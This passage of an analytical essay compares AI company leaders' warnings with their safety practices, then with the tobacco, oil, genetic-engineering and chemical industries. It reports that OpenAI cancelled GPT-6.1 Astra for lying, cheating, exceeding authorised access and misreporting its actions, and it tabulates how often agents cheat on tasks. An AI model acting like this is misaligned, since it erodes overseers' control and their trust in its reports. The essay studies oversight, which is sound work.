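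The practice score is the average of the five remaining domain grades. An A counts as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, a D as 1 and an F as 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Alarm rank | Average grade | Practice rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0.34 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1.80 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
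| Z.ai | 5 | 0.48 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.00 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 24) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 144/336 ≈ 0.57.

This is a moderate match, but randomly shuffling the seven companies would give a ρ at least this far from zero about one time in five. With only seven companies, passing the usual two-sided 5% test takes a nearly perfect match, with a ρ of about 0.79 or more, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 12. xAI alone contributes 16, so the result would have failed the test however closely the other six matched.

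Small decisions about xAI change the answer a great deal:

- If Musk ranks first for alarm and Amodei second, ρ falls to 0.39.
- If xAI is left out, ρ rises to 0.89, which just reaches the higher cut-off for six companies.
- If xAI is ranked by its own corporate statements, which hardly mention extreme risk, it drops to sixth for alarm and ρ rises to 0.93.

It would be wrong to drop xAI just because it doesn't fit the pattern. The last alternative, going by a company's documents, is more defensible, since they may reflect its policies better than its founder's remarks do. But people who claim that worried leaders run careful companies usually mean leaders such as Musk. The calculation can't show whether that claim is true, and pooling all four editions of the Index would not help much, because they cover mostly the same companies.

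Zuckerberg is among the most reassuring leaders, yet Meta's average grade is about three times xAI's. Fortune (2025) reported in December that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Musk kept warning about AI during those seven months, telling the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that it "could kill us all".

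xAI may have fallen partly because, for the first time, it didn't return the Institute's questionnaire. The Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. However, the reviewers also found "gaping holes" in the tests xAI did describe, and no procedure linking a dangerous result to a decision about release.

The Index does not include Nvidia or Amazon, whose leaders have been at least as reassuring as Zuckerberg. Including them could strengthen or eliminate the pattern.

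### Promises to pause

Following one company over time avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. Anthropic's warnings and promises diverged in early 2026. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. In February, Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous.

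According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaced Anthropic's unilateral, binding commitments with "recommendations for industry-wide safety", including the decision to consider pausing. Anthropic explicitly did not commit to following these recommendations unless other companies did. One reviewer thought this retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

There is a reasonable case for what Anthropic did. A company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals overtake it, and a promise it would break under pressure misleads anyone who relies on it. But a promise to pause only if competitors also pause offers the least protection when competition is fiercest.

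Other companies also weakened their safety promises. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Since both the alarmed and the reassuring companies weakened their promises, competition explains the change better than their leaders' messages do.

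Russell went further, saying in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But the frameworks mostly only allow companies to take rivals into account, and nobody can know how a company will use that permission until it has a dangerous model ready to sell.

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but neither offered to go first. Each wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

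### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, whatever its rivals did. Outside testing had often been limited until then, as an evaluation from the start of that month shows. METR (2026) had ten working days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

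The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is much better. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the evaluators have company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can make METR remove material only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how its models are built.

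Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

On 5 November METR published two reports that drew on a large amount of Anthropic's private information. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), audited part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators are meant to provide this kind of public check on how a company applies its own rules.

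METR's other report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public in August that the effect was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible but made the margin seem more comfortable than it was.

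Anthropic also cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason makes sense for a company that fears a race, and a company protecting trade secrets would give the same one. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take its word for what the missing evidence showed.

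Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

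These objections are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but METR did publish an unwelcome finding within weeks. A better test would be what happens after a much more damaging finding. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access also needs expertise and tests that other people can repeat.

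### Delayed and cancelled releases

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales and may let a rival get ahead, so holding it back is a more credible sign of concern about safety than a speech. But companies do not always hold models back.

| Model | What happened in 2026 | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Suspended in June, within days of its release | US Commerce Department |
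| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited to trusted partners before its public release in July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Meta's Muse agent | Delayed over safety and security | Meta |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September, before its planned October release | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model | Main training postponed from November to January | Anthropic |

According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government wanted time to assess what GPT-5.6 could do and had worried about Fable 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The delays to these two models are therefore weak evidence of how careful OpenAI or Anthropic is.

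OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is a more informative case. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

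The decision came two weeks after Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, so his company's conduct was consistent with his words. The July attack by OpenAI's agents may have prompted both. After that attack, releasing a model that was even worse at respecting limits would have been reckless regardless of what Altman had been saying.

The delay also made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. Zuckerberg makes this argument about market incentives, and Meta's decision to hold back Muse supports it. If a company that dislikes talk of doom and one that has just called for a slowdown both hold back faulty products, a delay does not distinguish between them.

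OpenAI's losses from scrapping Astra 6.1 were also limited. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models a week before the news broke, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit and noted that it had also paused development of other models over similar concerns, but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might have learned what the tests found only by using it.

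### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

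The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who had publicly supported Coxon, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but his stated reasons predated the resignation.

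Robinson's complaint deserves particular attention because his job was to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public, so he had seen both the work and how it was described. Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and had less time to observe it. Neither resignation shows that conditions were worse at these two companies than elsewhere.

Counting resignations would penalise companies for hiring people who care about safety. Someone who joined Anthropic because they fear extinction is more likely to leave in protest than someone who joined xAI to build a better chatbot. Departing employees also differ in how freely they can speak. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the Future of Life Institute's Index to have published a whistleblowing policy, while reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A lack of public complaints may therefore mean that staff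 are content or that they are afraid to complain.

### How often the models cheat

Another way to judge developers is to test their products. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
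| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI did best, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned about AI more consistently than OpenAI's Sam Altman. xAI's Grok cheated in about half its runs, which fits the company's poor grades. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, though Demis Hassabis leads the laboratory behind both, so a leader's attitude to risk can't explain much of the variation. A model's age, size and purpose probably matter more.

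Cheating rates are only indirect evidence of how a company behaves. A developer could train an honest model but guard it badly or use it internally for months before anyone tested it, while another could carefully control who uses a less honest model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor over deception, and the extra work may well have improved Astra's score, but nobody has published a comparison that would show how much.

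### Why some companies take more care

Leaders' fear of AI could lead them both to issue warnings and to take precautions. If so, a calm chief executive who started to sound worried would not make the company safer. Fear is evidently not enough by itself, because Musk has expressed it for twelve years and the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

A company's staff may affect its safety practices more than its leader does. By the end of July, nearly half the signatories of that month's statement on slowing AI worked at Anthropic, a far smaller company than Google. Employees like these can do careful work without orders and make it embarrassing for managers to cut corners. Meta's improvement also followed a change in personnel. Its AI laboratory is now led by Alexandr Wang, who before joining had co-written a warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors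 build biological weapons. After the reshuffle, the Institute noticed more emphasis on catastrophic risk in Meta's documents, even though Zuckerberg kept reassuring the public. This is some evidence that companies tend to behave more safely when the people who write their safety rules are alarmed about AI.

Money helps, since testing and security are expensive. A smaller developer such as Mistral could hardly match what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. But a lack of money doesn't explain every poor result. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and got a D+, and xAI belongs to SpaceX.

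The effect of market position is harder to separate from the effect of sounding the alarm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the top three for safety and also make many of the most powerful models. Powerful models have more dangerous abilities to test for, and attract more attention from governments and from customers such as banks. These three companies might therefore do more safety work than DeepSeek or Mistral even if none of their leaders had ever mentioned extinction. Anthropic has a further incentive because it markets itself as the careful company, and a scandal would damage it more than it would damage xAI.

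Laws are beginning to require some of these practices. The Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades in large part to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits, which could raise a company's grades even if its leader says and believes the same things as before.

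## Did alarm or reassurance predict conduct in other industries?

The AI industry's record covers a few companies over a few years. In some industries with longer records, courts, journalists and economists have compared what people said about a danger with what they did about it. Cigarette makers and oil companies reassured the public, molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments, and chemical companies promised to do better.

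| Case | Who spoke | What it cost them | Who could check at the time | What law followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, 1954 | Heads of tobacco companies | Advertisements and research grants | Almost nobody outside the companies | Warning labels from 1966, and a conspiracy ruling in 2006 |
| Oil and climate, 1989–2004 | Mobil, then ExxonMobil | About $31,000 per advertisement | Scientists could judge the claims, but outsiders could not see internal documents | The United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty |
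| Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Academic scientists | Delayed experiments | Colleagues, then funders and local committees | Conditions on federal grants, but no act of Congress |
| Chemicals, 1989 | A trade association | Whatever each member chose to spend | No outsider checked compliance, but emissions data were public | A reporting law had already come in 1986 |

### Cigarettes

On 4 January 1954, cigarette makers published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page reply to reports that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. According to *TIRC Announced*, it ran in more than 400 newspapers, was aimed at about 43 million Americans, and had 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors. The sponsors said they believed their products were not harmful and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in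 our business". They also promised to pay for research led by "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity".

The tobacco industry's public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran the industry's research committee from the floor below its offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The firm's head, John Hill, had persuaded the tobacco companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use research to create doubt (*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*).

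Internal documents show that some people in the tobacco industry already knew of evidence that contradicted its public reassurances. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A paper that circulated at Brown & Williamson in 1969 contains the words "Doubt is our product". Outsiders saw few such documents until lawsuits forced their release in the 1990s.

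The US government sued the companies in 1999. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they "had for decades conspired to deny the health effects of smoking", in the words of a later appeals judge, Sentelle. She imposed only minor sanctions because an appeals court had limited her powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported her ruling. The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, upheld most of it. The companies had to pay for advertisements correcting their past statements, and the first appeared in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the *Frank Statement* (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*).

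The companies' promise to put health first set no target that they could miss, and no outsider could enforce it. It is also unclear how much the promise reassured smokers. Cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 before rising again, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. The spread of filter cigarettes may have contributed as much to the recovery as anything the companies said.

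After the Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking, Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966. The same law barred states from requiring any other health warning on the packets, which suited the tobacco companies.

In 1997 Liggett, a cigarette maker that had not signed the *Frank Statement*, broke with the other companies and publicly admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, Kessler found that Liggett had left the conspiracy that year and helped investigators, and she exempted it from her remedies because it was unlikely to offend again. Liggett's admission coincided with better conduct, but the company made it while settling lawsuits that could have ruined it. It also held only 2.4% of the market and went on selling cigarettes.

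### Oil and the climate

Exxon began studying global warming seriously in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what the company and its predecessors said about global warming to different audiences. They collected 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from the *New York Times*. For each document, they recorded whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real, caused by people, serious and solvable. One of them classified every document, and the other independently classified a random sample of 36. They agreed 89% of the time on whether warming was real and caused by people.

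| Type of document | Number | Acknowledged that warming is real and caused by people (of those taking a position) | Doubted that it is solvable (of all documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 80% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position on whether people were warming the planet, 81% expressed doubt. One, published in 1997 shortly before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate emissions limits, said the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

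The figure for internal documents depends on a judgement about what scientists could reasonably have doubted. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about its cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. Without that allowance, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% both acknowledged and doubted it. Exxon's scientists were hardly being dishonest in 1982 when they said that nobody had yet detected the warming they expected. The better evidence comes from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when company scientists' papers contradicted advertorials from the same years.

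ExxonMobil says it has researched and discussed climate change openly, and Supran and Oreskes agree that it did not suppress the science. But half of its peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, while millions of people read the newspaper.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, replied in the journal that had published the study. He objected that the study covered under 3% of the advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had chosen. He also said it compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal documents, although the two companies did not merge until 1999 (InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*). Rockefeller charities helped to fund both the study and InsideClimate News, which had published many of the documents, so neither is neutral.

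The objection about the merger had some merit, since what one company knew does not prove that another was lying. In their *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes presented a 1983 Mobil report that described the greenhouse effect and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They also pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for the critical review Swarup cited, and that he had not disclosed this.

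*Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) answered the complaint about sampling with a much wider search, which gathered 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to the climate. Between 1989 and 2004, 39 took a position on whether people were causing warming, and 72% of those expressed doubt. That is lower than the earlier figure of 81%, but it still supports the original conclusion. ExxonMobil also expressed doubt after the merger, complaining in 2000 that an official American climate assessment rested "on unreliable models".

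ExxonMobil's own climate models had been quite reliable. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent scientists. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits over climate change, but anyone can check the projections against temperature records.

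After 2004 the advertisements became less dismissive but still weren't frank. Fifteen from 2005 onwards acknowledged human-caused warming, nearly all only by implication, and 13 used the word "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) argues that the company used talk of "risk" and consumer "demand" to present itself as a saviour. A company can therefore talk regularly about risk without plainly saying what the danger is or who is causing it.

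### Genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of work until they understood the danger better: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

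Several signatories had helped to invent the methods, so the pause they asked of their rivals also applied to their own work. Scientists appear to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the risk. Researchers would do the more dangerous experiments in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and would not do the most dangerous experiments at all.

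The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biological research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants.

This restraint mainly delayed the scientists' work, and some of them fell behind competitors. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, but failed. That year Genentech, co-founded by Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, got bacteria to make human insulin. The company worked with synthetic DNA and so avoided the strictest precautions.

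Cheating was hard to hide because the field was small, researchers depended on one another for materials, and anyone who wanted credit for an experiment had to publish how it was done. The checks were imperfect but had consequences. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and said they had destroyed the results. A few years later Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after trying gene therapy on patients abroad without approval.

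Congress debated several bills on the subject but passed none, so the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Many of these companies agreed to follow them anyway. The scientists also had some self-interest, since governing themselves was a way to avoid stricter laws.

The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The warning predicted careful behaviour much better than it predicted disaster. The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but later experiments under looser rules suggest that most of the feared danger did not exist.

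### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to join. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

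Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Members assessed themselves each year, and no outsider had to verify the results. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

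King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme worked. Under a law that Congress passed after Bhopal, American factories had been reporting their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The programme covered 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

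A pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they divided each release by the smallest spill of that chemical that companies had to report in an emergency:

weighted emissions = Σ (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds).

The threshold was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 for the mildest, so a pound of the first counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This kept a large paint factory from scoring worse than a small one merely because of its size.

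Members started out dirtier than similar non-members, perhaps because they needed the programme's help or wanted its good name. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after the start. It is safer to conclude that members improved no faster than non-members.

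Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress. But after 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. The stricter clean air laws Congress passed in 1990 could also explain some of the general improvement.

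The study measured toxic emissions, not accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. Still, few voluntary programmes have been tested this well. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because the law required every company to report, whether or not it had made a promise.

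King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police themselves after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave its assessments of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. The evaluators AI companies have invited in are informed but cannot impose penalties.

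By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

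### Famous cases and missing ones

These cases do not establish that people who raise the alarm behave better than people who reassure, because the only group that raised an early alarm was also the only one not made up of companies. Berg and his colleagues might have behaved just as carefully if they had spoken more calmly, and cigarette makers who warned of cancer in 1954 might still have fought every restriction. Separating the effect of the message from that of the speaker would take examples of companies that raised an early alarm about a profitable product. Liggett is not such an example, because its admission came more than forty years late.

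These cases are also famous because of how they turned out. Suppose 100 industries told the public their products were safe, and 95 of them were right. Those 95 would produce few trials or leaked memos, so a historian looking for examples would mostly find the other five. Reassurance would look like a sign of guilt even though it was usually true. Alarms have a similar problem, because people remember Asilomar better than they remember warnings that scientists gave and then ignored themselves.

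Asilomar is in some ways the least suitable model for AI, though it is the most tempting. The scientists of 1975 wanted discoveries and prizes, but most had no product to sell or investors to repay, and a public funder could enforce the rules they proposed. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would be too late.
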